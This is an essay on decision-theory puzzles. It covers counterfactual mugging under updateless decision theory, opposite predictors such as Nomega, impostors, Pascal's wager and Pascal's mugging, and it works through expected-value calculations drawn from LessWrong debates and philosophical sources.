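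You have spent much of your life trying to work out the marble's colour, and your credence that it is red has gone up and down. Without your knowledge, other people have also been collecting evidence, including your estimates, and betting on the colour in a prediction market, whose prices serve as probability estimates. Omega shows you the prices from the past few years. MBlume asks which information you should use to calculate the expected value of paying.

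If *p* is the probability of red, a policy of paying is worth *p* × 1,000 − (1 − *p*) × 1,000, which is positive when *p* is above one half. Suppose your credence in red was 0.4 at twenty and 0.7 at forty, and the market's last price before Omega looked was 0.45. You should pay if you use your credence at forty, but refuse if you use your credence at twenty or the market price. If you take into account that Omega has just told you the marble is blue, *p* is zero and you should refuse.

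This difficulty is easy to miss in Nesov's case because the prize is large and the coin is fair. With $10,000 to win and $100 to lose, paying is the better policy whenever *p* is above 1/101, about 1 per cent, so it would be the better policy on all three of these earlier estimates. And because the coin is fair, your credence in heads was one half at every moment before the toss, so it makes no difference which moment you go back to.

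One reader thought the answer was to use all the information you have. Another replied that we normally do this, but that it can't be right here. You need the probability of red given that Omega was going to look in the urn, not given that it has looked and is now asking you to pay. Looking into the urn after Omega has announced the colour doesn't count. The reply mentioned hindsight bias, which causes a similar problem in court. Judges deciding whether someone took a reasonable risk must estimate how likely an accident seemed beforehand, even though they know it happened.

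But a court can ask what the person knew when she acted, whereas the dispute in MBlume's case is about which moment to use. Omega's existence is more like the marble than the coin in this respect. Your credence in such a being may have changed many times, so "before you knew about Omega" doesn't specify a single value.

### Leong's challenge

Chris Leong, who named the Direct Application Fallacy, leaned towards paying but thought it much harder to justify than most people assumed. Someone who refuses can admit that she would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but deny that this is relevant now that it has landed tails. Repeating that paying looked like a good deal before the toss doesn't answer her, because she never disputed it.

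She also never promised to pay. Leong thought that people who would have promised, if they had known, still have to explain why they should act as though they did. Newcomb's problem doesn't give them an explanation, because acting there as though you had committed yourself to one box will probably get you the million, whereas in counterfactual mugging you can act as though you had never committed yourself, find that you hadn't, and still have your $100. Yudkowsky had defended one-boxing by arguing that rational people should care about winning, however they reason. Leong pointed out that after tails, the person who wins seems to be the one who keeps the money.

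He also considered paying as a kind of insurance. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 50 chance that the case for refusing is mistaken and that paying is really worth $4,950. Then you should pay, though only just:

0.02 × $4,950 − 0.98 × $100 = $1

Leong accepted this as practical advice, but it doesn't tell us whether the case for refusing *is* mistaken.

His main critic answered that when we think about decision theory, we are choosing how to make future decisions. Judged from now, a method that makes you pay has a higher expected value than one that makes you refuse. The critic also thought there was something wrong with a method that leads you to make plans and then break them. It is reasonable to plan to go to a shop and turn back when you learn that it is closed, but it would be odd to plan to go *even if it is closed* and then turn back for that reason. Someone who hopes now that she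 will pay after tails, but refuses when tails comes up, seems to be doing the same thing.

Leong did not object to adopting a policy for future muggings, but he asked what to do in one you already face, which Omega set up before you had considered the matter. The critic doubted that we can say much about an agent who appears from nowhere, faces one decision and disappears. Real agents have to learn what situation they are in, and one that refused a few times before learning to pay would not be clearly irrational. In a single case with no history, the critic thought, almost any behaviour could be reasonable. Leong replied that this sounded a lot like admitting that it is reasonable not to pay. He seems right, since the best arguments for paying concern agents who can prepare. He also asked the critic to imagine that Omega wants your hand instead of $100, and would have saved your life if the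 coin had landed the other way. Many people who would willingly hand over the money would find that harder to accept.

Another argument for paying uses a symmetrical version of the case. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Whichever way it lands, people who always pay leave with $9,900 and people who always refuse leave with nothing, so caring about what you would have done can make you richer. But in Nesov's version, people who pay after tails always end up $100 poorer, so you can accept the argument for the symmetrical case and still think they are making a mistake.

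### How long to ignore the coin

Paying once may seem noble, or at least harmless. In a variation from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega returns every week forever and asks for another $100 because of the same coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought you $10,000 for each week in which you would have paid if it had landed tails.

After 100 weeks, you have given Omega $10,000. Before the toss, a policy of paying for those weeks had an expected value of 100 × $4,950 = $495,000, so someone who always ignores the result will keep paying. According to the essay, many readers will probably have growing doubts as the weeks pass, and by the hundredth week you may feel foolish for spending so much on a world in which the coin landed heads.

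It considers a compromise called "Eventual Learning". You still choose policies from an earlier position, but that position moves forward over time, so you eventually take every fact into account. Suppose you always judge by what you knew a year ago. If Omega keeps using the same coin, you learned about the offer and the coin on the same day, so you never judge from a position where you know about the offer but not the coin. For the first year you set both aside, and after that you take both into account and refuse. But if Omega tosses a new coin every week, then after a year you judge from a position where you know Omega's habits but not this week's toss. The $4,950 calculation starts from that position, so you should pay.

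An imaginary critic in the essay objects that a person who reasons like this will want to change herself, because from her earlier position she could see that it would be better never to take the coin into account. The essay replies that this is a good reason only if she should trust that earlier position. When we analyse a puzzle, we choose a prior that describes it correctly, but a real person may have started with beliefs she was right to abandon.

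Ignoring a mathematical fact is even harder to justify. Omega could replace the coin with a distant digit of π and ask for money if the digit is odd. Before you calculate the digit, you might treat odd and even as equally likely. But while we can imagine the coin landing heads, it is much less clear what it would mean for the digit to have been different. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues that an AI that bets on digits of π as it would on coins seems bound to keep paying, even once the answer looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

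### A position that nobody has held

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to people who pay in cases like these, and doesn't think choosing a certain loss is always irrational. But he finds it very unclear which position they should judge their policies from. If they are supposed to judge from a time before they knew some fact, that time could be last week, their childhood, or an imaginary state before they had learned anything. Many people grew up with religious beliefs they have since rejected, and would not want those beliefs to determine how they use their money today. A mind that had learned nothing might not even know that 2 + 2 isn't 5.

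Carlsmith notes that in a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π, there may never have been a time when you knew what Omega was going to do but didn't know the digit. You would then have to judge your policy from a position that nobody has ever been in. He doesn't know how we should choose such a position, or how we could tell which policy would be best from it. The same problem arises with Nesov's coin, because Omega tells you about the deal only after the toss.

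One response is to decide today what you would do if Omega ever came to you, which you can do from your actual position rather than an imagined one. But you haven't met Omega yet, so you have to decide without knowing that it exists. For now, it is only one of many beings that might exist and reward or punish you for the policy you choose.

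## Other beings that might exist: opposite predictors and impostors

Other beings might exist, such as Nomega, who would reward you for being someone who refuses to pay Omega, or an impostor who would claim to be Omega and take your $100.

### An opposite predictor

In 2020, a LessWrong member who had changed sides on counterfactual mugging many times argued that UDT doesn't tell you to pay after all. The usual calculation includes only two possibilities, heads and tails. The member added a third, in which Nomega exists instead of Omega. Nomega gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega after tails, and nothing to anyone who would pay. Suppose that before you meet either being, you consider them equally likely:

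| | Prior credence | If your policy is to pay | If your policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega exists, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega exists, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega exists | 0.5 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

Refusing is worth about twice as much as paying. Meeting Omega later doesn't restore the argument for paying, because you learn from Omega's request both that you aren't dealing with Nomega and that the coin didn't land heads.

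The two beings don't have to be equally likely for this to work. Let *n* be Nomega's share of the credence you divide between them. Paying is then worth (1 − *n*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *n* × $10,000, so paying is better when

*n* < 4,950/14,950 = 99/299

or about 33 per cent. Omega has to be slightly more than twice as likely as Nomega. It doesn't matter how unlikely they both are. If your credence in Omega is one in a billion, a credence in Nomega of half that is enough to make refusing the better policy.

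Nomega has an advantage here because it always pays people who would refuse, whereas Omega pays only after heads. If Nomega also tossed a coin and paid only after heads, refusing would be worth $2,500 in the table, $25 more than paying. The threshold for *n* would rise to 99/199, slightly under a half. Refusing would still be ahead at even odds because only people who pay ever lose $100.

The idea dates from 2009, when a commenter called Caspian described a being named "No-mega" in the original discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*. Caspian also imagined a magic box with a number *p* written on it. When you open the box, No-mega comes out with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays the usual game. Another commenter worked out that, before opening the box, you should commit to paying if *p* is below 9/29, about 31 per cent. The method is the same as above, but the commenter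 used a loss of $1,000 instead of $100. With Nesov's payoffs, the threshold is 99/299.

Yudkowsky asked what No-mega was predicting. He said he would get the $10,000 only if No-mega considered what he would do *knowing about No-mega*. Someone who has never imagined such a being can't take it into account when choosing a policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as a general limit on UDT, which "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations". Caspian's box is easy because it contains only two beings and gives the probability of each.

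### Does this defeat every thought experiment?

Once you allow Nomega, it is hard to rule out other invented beings. Another commenter on the 2009 thread proposed MetaOmega, who pays you $10,000 only if Nomega wouldn't, and O-mega, who kills your family unless you follow "Alphabetic Decision Theory". The commenter felt that Nomega was a kind of cheating, but had no formal way to tell a legitimate decision problem from an illegitimate one.

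Nesov made a similar complaint in 2020. He said the argument proves too much, because adding the right Nomega can justify any conclusion for a chooser who cares about what might have happened. Nomega might pay $50,000 to people who *would* pay Omega, or it might reward people who betray the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, or reward people who cooperate.

Newcomb's problem shows that he is right. Suppose you think you are equally likely to meet an infallible predictor with the usual two boxes or a being who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes from that predictor. A policy of one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,500. UDT would then recommend two-boxing, although much of its appeal is that it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

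Nesov concluded that we should assume there are no Nomegas in a thought experiment unless its author includes them. This rule is sensible, since nobody could learn anything from a puzzle whose answer depended on whatever being a reader thought of next. But the rule doesn't show that the 2020 calculation is mistaken. People who choose policies from their priors might simply have a problem that other people don't. Someone who follows CDT or EDT and is standing in front of the predictor can ignore a being who exists only in a world she has already ruled out.

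Nesov seems to have accepted that the problem is real outside the puzzle. According to another LessWrong member who pressed him about it, he admitted he didn't know what he would do if he met Omega in real life, because that depends on whether Omegas outnumber Nomegas.

### Whether opposite beings cancel out

The 2020 argument includes a comparison between committing to pay Omega and accepting Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that you should try to believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward in heaven, however small, has a higher expected value than anything finite.

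The best-known objection to Pascal's Wager is that there might be other gods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* recounts Denis Diderot's eighteenth-century complaint that an imam could use the same argument. In 1966, James Cargile showed how easily one can invent more gods. For every real number *x*, we can imagine a god who prefers contemplating *x* to doing anything else. The closest parallel to Nomega is the "perverse master" from a 1983 work by Martin, mentioned in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*. He punishes people who wager for him and rewards people who don't.

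One reply is that these beings cancel out. For every Nomega who rewards refusing, we can imagine a "Yes-mega" who gives the same reward for paying. If you have no reason to think one more likely than the other, their effects on your decision add up to zero, so you need to consider only Omega.

Anyone who gives this reply must also explain why Omega has no opposite that cancels it. The LessWrong commenter who defended the reply defined a being's opposite as one that looks and talks the same but swaps how it treats payers and refusers. Omega's opposite would therefore say that it rewards people who pay, but actually reward people who refuse. Omega is honest in the puzzle, so the commenter considered a lying version much less likely. An honest opposite would announce the reverse rule and judge you by how you treat it rather than Omega. You could plan to respond differently to that being, so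 it would give you no reason to refuse Omega.

This deals with Omega's own opposites reasonably well, although it assumes your prior makes honest beings more common than liars. The bigger problem is that the other beings have to cancel almost exactly. Suppose your prior credence is one in a billion for Omega and about one in a million each for Nomega and Yes-mega. If the last two are exactly equally likely, you should pay. But if Nomega is even 0.1 per cent more likely than Yes-mega, the difference gives someone who refuses an expected $0.00001, about twice what someone who pays can expect from Omega's offer. Nobody can estimate credences this precisely. Having no reason to think Nomega is more likely than Yes-mega is also different from having a reason to think they are equally likely. The commenter admitted being uneasy about this.

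Pascal's wager raises the same difficulty. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, considers a god who saves only people who don't believe in any god. Some critics say that the wager fails if this god has any chance of existing, because not believing then has an infinite expected value too. Duncan disagrees, and imagines a choice between two lottery tickets. An urn contains a million marbles, one white and the rest black. One ticket wins if you draw a black marble and the other wins if you draw the white one. The first ticket is obviously better, and it still seems obviously better if the prize is infinite, even though both tickets then have an infinite expected value. So it should matter which god is more probable, even when both offer heaven.

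Duncan suggests replacing the infinite reward with an enormous finite one. Believing in Christianity is then better than believing in no god if a god who saves only Christians is even slightly more probable than one who saves only non-believers. He argues that Pascal's defenders can't show that the first god is more probable, so the wager still fails, but for a more modest reason.

His argument also applies to Omega. The mere possibility of Nomega isn't enough to show that you should refuse to pay, because you need some idea of which being is more likely. Being unable to compare them doesn't automatically favour refusing either. The 2020 argument was that it's best to ignore imaginary gods and therefore not to commit to paying. Nesov answered that in an expected value calculation, leaving things as they are is just another option. If Omega exists, a policy of refusing costs you an expected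 $4,950.

Some of Pascal's defenders claim to know which gods are more likely. The philosopher Jeff Jordan suggests dismissing outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". No religious tradition supports Omega or Nomega, but we know of people who behave a little like them. Many people would rather help someone who would have helped them if their luck had been reversed, which is roughly Omega's rule. Few people give money to strangers for being unwilling to make such a deal. But a bank might well prefer a cashier who would never hand $100 to a stranger who described a coin toss. I think human behaviour makes Omega slightly more likely than Nomega, but it is weak evidence about beings with such unusual powers.

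### Whether Nomega is more complicated

Two other defenders of Pascal, William Lycan and George Schlesinger, argue that scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits their observations, and that a perfect God is simpler than any rival. People have made a similar argument from simplicity for Omega.

It relies on a *simplicity prior*, which gives more credence to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In the usual version, you write each hypothesis as a computer program, and every extra bit (a zero or a one) halves its weight. One participant in the 2020 discussion argued that Nomega must have a longer description than Omega. Nomega reacts to what you would do if you met Omega, so to describe Nomega you have to describe Omega's game and add something. If the addition takes 100 bits, Nomega's weight is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

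The argument would work with a much smaller difference. If Nomega needed one extra bit, it would be half as likely as Omega, and refusing would be worth about $3,333, slightly more than the $3,300 for paying. If it needed two, it would be a quarter as likely, and paying would be worth $3,960, compared with $2,000 for refusing.

It is less clear that Nomega needs even two extra bits. After heads, Omega has to work out what you would have done if the coin had landed tails. Nomega has to work out the same thing, so both descriptions must include the situation in which Omega asks you for money. Nomega's description can leave out tossing the coin and collecting the $100. The participant answered that Nomega could have taken an interest in any imaginary situation, and you need extra bits to specify this one. But Omega could also have offered many other deals. I don't think anyone can say which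 program would be shorter without writing both.

Even a difference of 100 bits would not rule out a richer Nomega. It would have to offer something worth more than about $6 × 10³³ to outweigh Omega. That amount is absurd, but even a larger number, such as 10⁴⁰, takes little space to write. The complexity reply therefore works only if credence also falls as the promised reward grows, which is a central issue in Pascal's mugging.

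The length of a description also depends on the language. In a language with a short word for Nomega and none for Omega, Nomega would be the simpler being. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that the choice of language can determine the behaviour of AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with a prior covering an enormous range of possible worlds and tries to get as much reward as it can. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, there is a prior that meets the formal definition of a universal prior and makes AIXI follow that rule.

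A prior can make AIXI follow a rule, even one as arbitrary as never paying anyone called Omega. It does this by giving most of the weight to a world that seems normal until AIXI breaks the rule, and then sends it to "hell", where it never gets any reward again. AIXI expects this, so it never breaks the rule and never finds out whether hell exists. The paper calls this a "dogmatic prior". Most people would consider such a prior unreasonable, but it is still a simplicity prior, so they would have to object to it on other grounds.

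### Omega has been seen and Nomega has not

To many people, the obvious difference between the two beings is that Omega is standing in front of you. You have excellent evidence that Omega exists and no evidence that Nomega does.

*Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* raises the same dilemma as Nesov's readers did. If a chooser updates on meeting Omega, she should also update on the result of the coin flip. If she doesn't update, meeting Omega can't change her policy.

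One participant in the 2020 discussion tried to escape the dilemma with an example about buttons. A follower of UDT will see a red button, a green button and a sign. There is a 75 per cent chance that the sign will offer $5 for pressing red and a 25 per cent chance that it will offer $5 for pressing green. It turns out to offer $5 for green. She should press green, even though she still treats the world with the other sign as three times as important, because what she does on seeing this sign has no effect in that world, where she would press red. She therefore acts as though she had updated, and the participant argued that she should do the same on meeting Omega.

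The example works because you can give yourself a separate instruction for each sign. You can't do this with Omega and Nomega, because Nomega never asks you to do anything and pays you according to your instruction for meeting Omega. Changing that instruction changes what happens in both worlds. The original poster made this point, and added that the argument about having no influence would also apply to the coin. If seeing Omega allowed you to ignore the world with Nomega, seeing tails should allow you to ignore the world with heads.

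More evidence wouldn't help. In another LessWrong discussion, someone imagined that Omega proves to you that no Nomega exists before asking for the $100. For a chooser who doesn't update, this proof has the same status as seeing the coin. She learns from it which world she is in, but she still cares about the others. Another participant concluded that Omega would have to show her that Nomega had never been a serious possibility in her prior. No one could learn that just by meeting Omega and not meeting Nomega.

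Nesov solved this by setting aside the coin but not the game. He admitted he had no deeper reason than that this leaves a problem we can solve. In the thread that posed the dilemma, one participant said that readers are supposed to disregard other situations because Omega can make you believe it. If a reasonable prior favoured Nomega, the participant would change the thought experiment until it didn't.

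That is the stipulated reading again, and it doesn't help someone decide whether to adopt UDT when she doesn't know what other beings might care about her policy.

### How much depends on the prior

The philosopher and AI researcher Abram Demski, who wrote *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, thought the 2020 argument was essentially right. He thought UDT can recommend almost anything in a given situation, depending on the prior. But he still found it most useful to ask what UDT recommends in the usual way, by assuming that nothing else in the prior affects the decision, as long as people remember they are assuming this. He also pointed out that outside influences are more likely to change the answer when the puzzle itself is improbable. Few other possibilities will outweigh Omega's game if you give it a 10 per cent credence, but a great many could if you give it one in a billion.

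Another participant replied that every decision theory needs some assumption of this kind. Someone who analyses an experiment using CDT doesn't allow for a refrigerator falling out of the sky and crushing the equipment. The equivalent for UDT is a funding agency that will pay for the experiment only if the results look right. The agency doesn't touch the equipment, but the scientists behave differently because of how it would respond to the results. Both possibilities are real, but neither belongs in a simple model.

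The comparison is fair, but we know from experience that refrigerators rarely fall from the sky. Demski's later essay explains why experience helps UDT less. He imagines that you began with a 50 per cent credence in being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update on everything they learn. If the reward is large enough, under UDT you should refuse Omega because of it, even after a lifetime on Earth without meeting one of these lizards.

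When someone objected that people who update can have strange priors too, Demski agreed. A person could begin life convinced that God rewards people after death for not eating apples, and never eat one. But he thought the problem was much worse for UDT. Someone who updates can become less confident about the apple rule as evidence comes in, and other people can correct her expectations. Evidence doesn't reduce the weight of Lizard World for a follower of UDT, because she keeps using her original prior.

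She also can't easily avoid the problem by leaving lizards out of her prior. According to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in. But a broad prior will contain many strange worlds. The essay considers treating possible worlds as parties that bargain with one another, so that a "greedy" one like Lizard World couldn't demand too much from the rest. Demski presents this as a research direction and doesn't claim to have worked it out.

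UDT has much less trouble when the prior is clear. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a card game in which Alice wants to hide whether her card is high or low. When she gets a low card, she might do better by showing it. But if she always showed low cards, her opponent would know that any hidden card was high, so she may do better overall by hiding every card. The game has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, since Alice gives something up when her card is low for the sake of the case where she got a high one. But she knows how likely each card was and doesn't have to guess how many other beings are interested in her policy.

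### Impostors

Impostors are much more plausible than Nomega, because an impostor only has to want $100, while Nomega has to care what you would do in a situation that may never arise. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* wrote "My name is Omega" and asked every reader for $100, saying a coin had landed tails. Someone replied that he hadn't given them a good reason to believe him.

Nesov answered this kind of worry by saying that you commit to paying only in the situation he described, where you know that Omega is honest. In practice you could never be sure you were in that situation, so you would need to know how much doubt you could have before paying became a bad policy. No one in the thread works this out, but it is easy to calculate from Nesov's payoffs.

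Suppose impostors always ask for $100 and never pay anyone. If your policy is to pay, each genuine game is worth $4,950 to you beforehand, and each impostor costs you $100. You therefore gain from the policy as long as there are fewer than

4,950 / 100 = 49.5

impostors for every genuine game. The real Omega asks for money in only half of its games, so at this point there are 99 requests from impostors for every genuine one. In other words, you should pay if your credence that the person asking is genuine is above 1 per cent.

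You can check this by imagining 100 requests, one of them genuine. Paying all of them costs $10,000. For each genuine request after tails, you can expect one genuine $10,000 prize after heads, so you break even.

This threshold applies to someone who sets aside how the coin landed. CDT and EDT still recommend refusing, however confident you are that Omega is genuine.

The calculation also assumes that impostors don't know your policy. If they did, they would target people who pay. The relevant number is therefore how many impostors would approach someone *known* to pay, which could easily be more than 49.5 for every genuine game. People who refuse lose nothing to impostors.

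Collecting evidence can protect you from impostors, though not from Nomega. Suppose there are 10,000 impostors for every genuine game. Before paying, you ask the stranger to write down predictions of your next ten choices between left and right, and then you make the choices. An impostor who guesses will get all ten right about once in 1,024 tries, so roughly ten will pass. If Omega is willing to take the test, paying only those who pass is worth about $3,970 for each genuine game, whereas paying everyone would lose almost $1 million.

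The test shows only that the stranger can predict you, and a real predictor could still be lying about the prize. You could check this by seeing whether anyone ever wins. Suppose the same stranger comes back every week with a new coin, and you start with even odds that the game is genuine. If it is, someone who always pays should win about half the time, so each week that brings another request instead of a win halves the odds. Your credence that the game is genuine is about 1.5 per cent by the sixth request in a row, when you should still pay, and about 0.8 per cent by the seventh, when you should stop.

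UDT gives the same advice without updating. Evaluated at the start, an instruction to pay on a seventh request in a row has an expected gain of about $39 from the genuine game and an expected loss of $50 to the impostor. You can refuse the seventh request without losing anything in the earlier weeks, because the impostor acts the same whatever your policy is and the real Omega judges each week separately. But Nomega's reward depends on the instruction you would follow with the real Omega, so you can't avoid the conflict by learning to tell Nomega from Omega.

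The 1 per cent threshold is the $100 payment divided by the $10,000 prize. An impostor can lower it at no cost by promising a larger prize. If the promised prize is $1 million, a credence of 0.01 per cent is enough.

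## Pascal's mugging: when the stranger's power is in doubt

An impostor can make up for a lack of credibility by promising a larger prize, and the man in Pascal's mugging does much the same by making a larger threat.

### A threat against 3↑↑↑↑3 people

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A mugger says that unless you give him $5, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers (3 to the 3 to the 3, and so on) that contains 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again.

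The stranger's story is very unlikely, because it requires our world to be a computer simulation and him to be in touch with someone outside it who has almost unlimited computing power. A simplicity prior gives such an elaborate story a tiny credence. But the number of victims makes the story only slightly longer to describe, because a short program can calculate 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky imagines a credence that begins with a decimal point and enough zeros to fill the Bible. If you multiply 3↑↑↑↑3 by that, the result is still, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

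His follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), uses smaller numbers to show where penalizing complex stories stops helping. If the mugger offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), you can answer that his story would take more than 332 bits to write out, which brings your credence below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and cancels the googol. He could then offer to save a googolplex lives (a 1 followed by a googol zeros). To cancel that, his story would have to contain more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, but changing "googol" to "googolplex" adds only four letters.

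Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, but he couldn't find a rule that explained why refusing was right. He considered a rule that gives less credence to worlds that take a lot of computing. This would justify refusing, but it would also favor the view that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies.

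### If you take his power as given

The case is difficult because the man gives you no good reason to believe him. If the author stipulated that the man has these powers and will keep his word, you would be choosing between giving up $5 and letting more people die than have ever lived, and almost everyone would pay.

In counterfactual mugging, Nesov stipulates that you trust Omega completely. The problem is difficult even then, and doubting Omega only avoids it. In Pascal's mugging, a reader who doubts the mugger still has to say how small her credence in his threat is and whether she should multiply it by 3↑↑↑↑3, the number of people he threatens to kill.

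*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, by the essayist Gwern, separates the problem of how to assess arbitrary claims from the problem of how to value unlikely but enormous payoffs. An author can settle the first by stipulating a probability and leave the second open. For example, you could accept that you have exactly a one in a trillion chance of saving a quadrillion people for $5, and still ask whether a chance that small should decide what you do.

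### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring him 100 livres the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of this. When the mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres, Pascal says he is much less likely to receive that than 100.

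The mugger then claims to have magical powers from the "Seventh Dimension", and asks how likely he is to keep any promise he might make, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The 10 livres are worth as much to him as one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

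Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Pascal seems to err by naming a single credence before he hears what the mugger will promise. He was more careful when the offer was money, lowering his credence as the offer rose. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Peter Baumann made this objection in 2009 and found it extremely implausible that the credence would be independent of the offer.

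Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's numbers were too small to show the real problem. He would assign a credence below 10⁻¹⁸ to a random person having such powers. With a credence that low, Pascal could refuse this offer, but the mugger could then promise more. Pascal can keep refusing only if his credence keeps falling as the promise grows.

### How fast credence has to fall

Let *p* be your credence that the stranger will deliver, and *N* the value of what he promises. The offer is worth *pN*, so you maximize expected value by paying if *pN* is more than he asks for. If *p* stays the same as *N* increases, *pN* grows without limit, so he can always make a large enough promise.

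Suppose you have a credence of 1 in 10,000 that a stranger would keep a promise to bring you $100. This table shows what larger promises are worth if *p* falls at three different rates, using the formulas 1/(1,000√*N*), 1/(100*N*) and 1/*N*²:

| Promise | *p* falls more slowly than 1/*N* | *p* falls in proportion to 1/*N* | *p* falls faster than 1/*N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |
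| $1 million | $1 | 1 cent | 0.0001 cents |
| $10 billion | $100 | 1 cent | 0.00000001 cents |

With the first formula, a stranger who wants $5 only has to promise more than $25 million, while promising more never helps him with the other two.

Someone who wants to refuse therefore needs a reason for *p* to fall at least as fast as 1/*N* as *N* grows. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that if you can imagine 3↑↑↑↑3 people, you can also imagine a credence of one in 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky replied that you have to calculate your credence somehow and can't choose whatever value is convenient. Another commenter pointed out that a mugger has an incentive to exaggerate, so you learn very little from his number once it is too large for you to check. This is a good reason to distrust large numbers, but it doesn't show that *p* falls fast enough. If even one mugger in a trillion trillion would tell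 the truth about 3↑↑↑↑3 people, you should still pay.

### Penalising claims of influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason in the same discussion. Suppose one person in a town of 1,000 has a button that decides what happens to everyone there. If all you know is that you live in the town, your credence that you have the button should be 1 in 1,000. In a town of a million, it should be one in a million. In general, the more people a single person's decision affects, the less likely any given one of them is to be that person.

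Under what Yudkowsky calls a *leverage penalty*, if the mugger claims that you can decide the fate of *N* people, your credence in his claim before you see any evidence should be about 1/*N*. Multiplying *N* by a billion then divides that credence by a billion, so the expected number of deaths stays the same.

Gwern objects that this rule is too pessimistic about ordinary problems. If humanity survives for thousands of years, what we do about global warming could affect trillions of people, so under the rule we would have to start with only about a one in a trillion chance that we can do anything about it. But evidence can easily overcome odds like these. Any exact sequence of 40 coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a trillion, yet you believe the sequence you got as soon as you see it.

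Yudkowsky makes the same point with a much larger number. Suppose the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far will determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. He estimates the prior credence that we are in such a position at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior would take about 226 bits of evidence, and your eyes send your brain about a million bits every second. If nearly everything you see is something only an early inhabitant of Earth would see, you can soon be confident that you are one.

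Gwern's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that in an infinite universe everyone could be in a position to affect *N* other people, because there would always be enough others. Hanson's argument relies on influential positions being rare, so it seems to need a finite number of people. Yudkowsky suspects that infinity itself is the problem in such cases, but doesn't resolve them.

### Whether 1/*N* is the right rate

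Gwern prefers a prior *p* that falls in proportion to 1/*N* to one that falls faster, because a mugger could exploit the faster one by splitting up his offer. Instead of asking for $20 at once, he could ask for one cent 2,000 times and promise correspondingly less each time. If *p* falls faster than 1/*N*, you might accept all the small offers and refuse the large one, although the totals are the same. Gwern says this can't happen if *p* is proportional to 1/*N*.

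That seems to be wrong. If your credence makes every promise worth $1 to you, whatever its size, you should refuse to pay $20 for a promise of $2 billion. But if the mugger asks for one cent and promises $1 million, that promise is also worth $1, so you should accept the offer all 2,000 times. You would treat the two cases alike only if your credence didn't fall at all as the promise grew, and that is what got Bostrom's Pascal into trouble. A better solution is to judge the 2,000 offers together, because they all come from the same man, and if he is lying about the first he is probably lying about the rest.

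In Yudkowsky's example, the mugger's target exploits the 1/*N* rule. She gives a credence of exactly 1/*N* to the mugger's offer to save *N* people for $5, so she expects to save one life. She then haggles, and pays one cent to save *N*/500 people instead. Her credence in the smaller offer is 500/*N*, so she still expects to save one life, for much less money.

Saving one life for $5 would still be worthwhile, so the leverage penalty alone doesn't explain why you should refuse. Also, if a promise to save *N* people is worth one life whatever *N* is, the total value of all the promises someone might keep is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on forever. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, which makes most of these terms much smaller and should allow the sum to converge. He presented this as his best idea at the time and expected readers to find faults in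 it.

### When the sky opens

A credence of 1/*N* can be so small that no evidence could overcome it. In the main story of *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger asks for $5 to save a googolplex lives, and you refuse because your credence that he will do it is one in a googolplex. A gap edged with blue fire then opens in the sky and shows the mugger sitting at a computer. People in the next street scream, so they evidently see it too. You admit that he may well run the universe, but you still don't believe that your $5 will save a googolplex lives.

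You would need about a googol bits of evidence to change your mind. At a million bits a second, a brain takes in only about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits in a century. There is also always a minute chance that your neurons have rearranged themselves at random and produced a false experience. That chance is still larger than one in a googolplex.

The same prior could interfere with science. A few days later in the story, a colleague shows you some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. You work out that, if they are correct, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so the equations imply that we have enormous influence, and the prior leads you to reject them. This is a serious problem, because whether we can believe a theory of dark energy should not depend on how many people could benefit from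 it.

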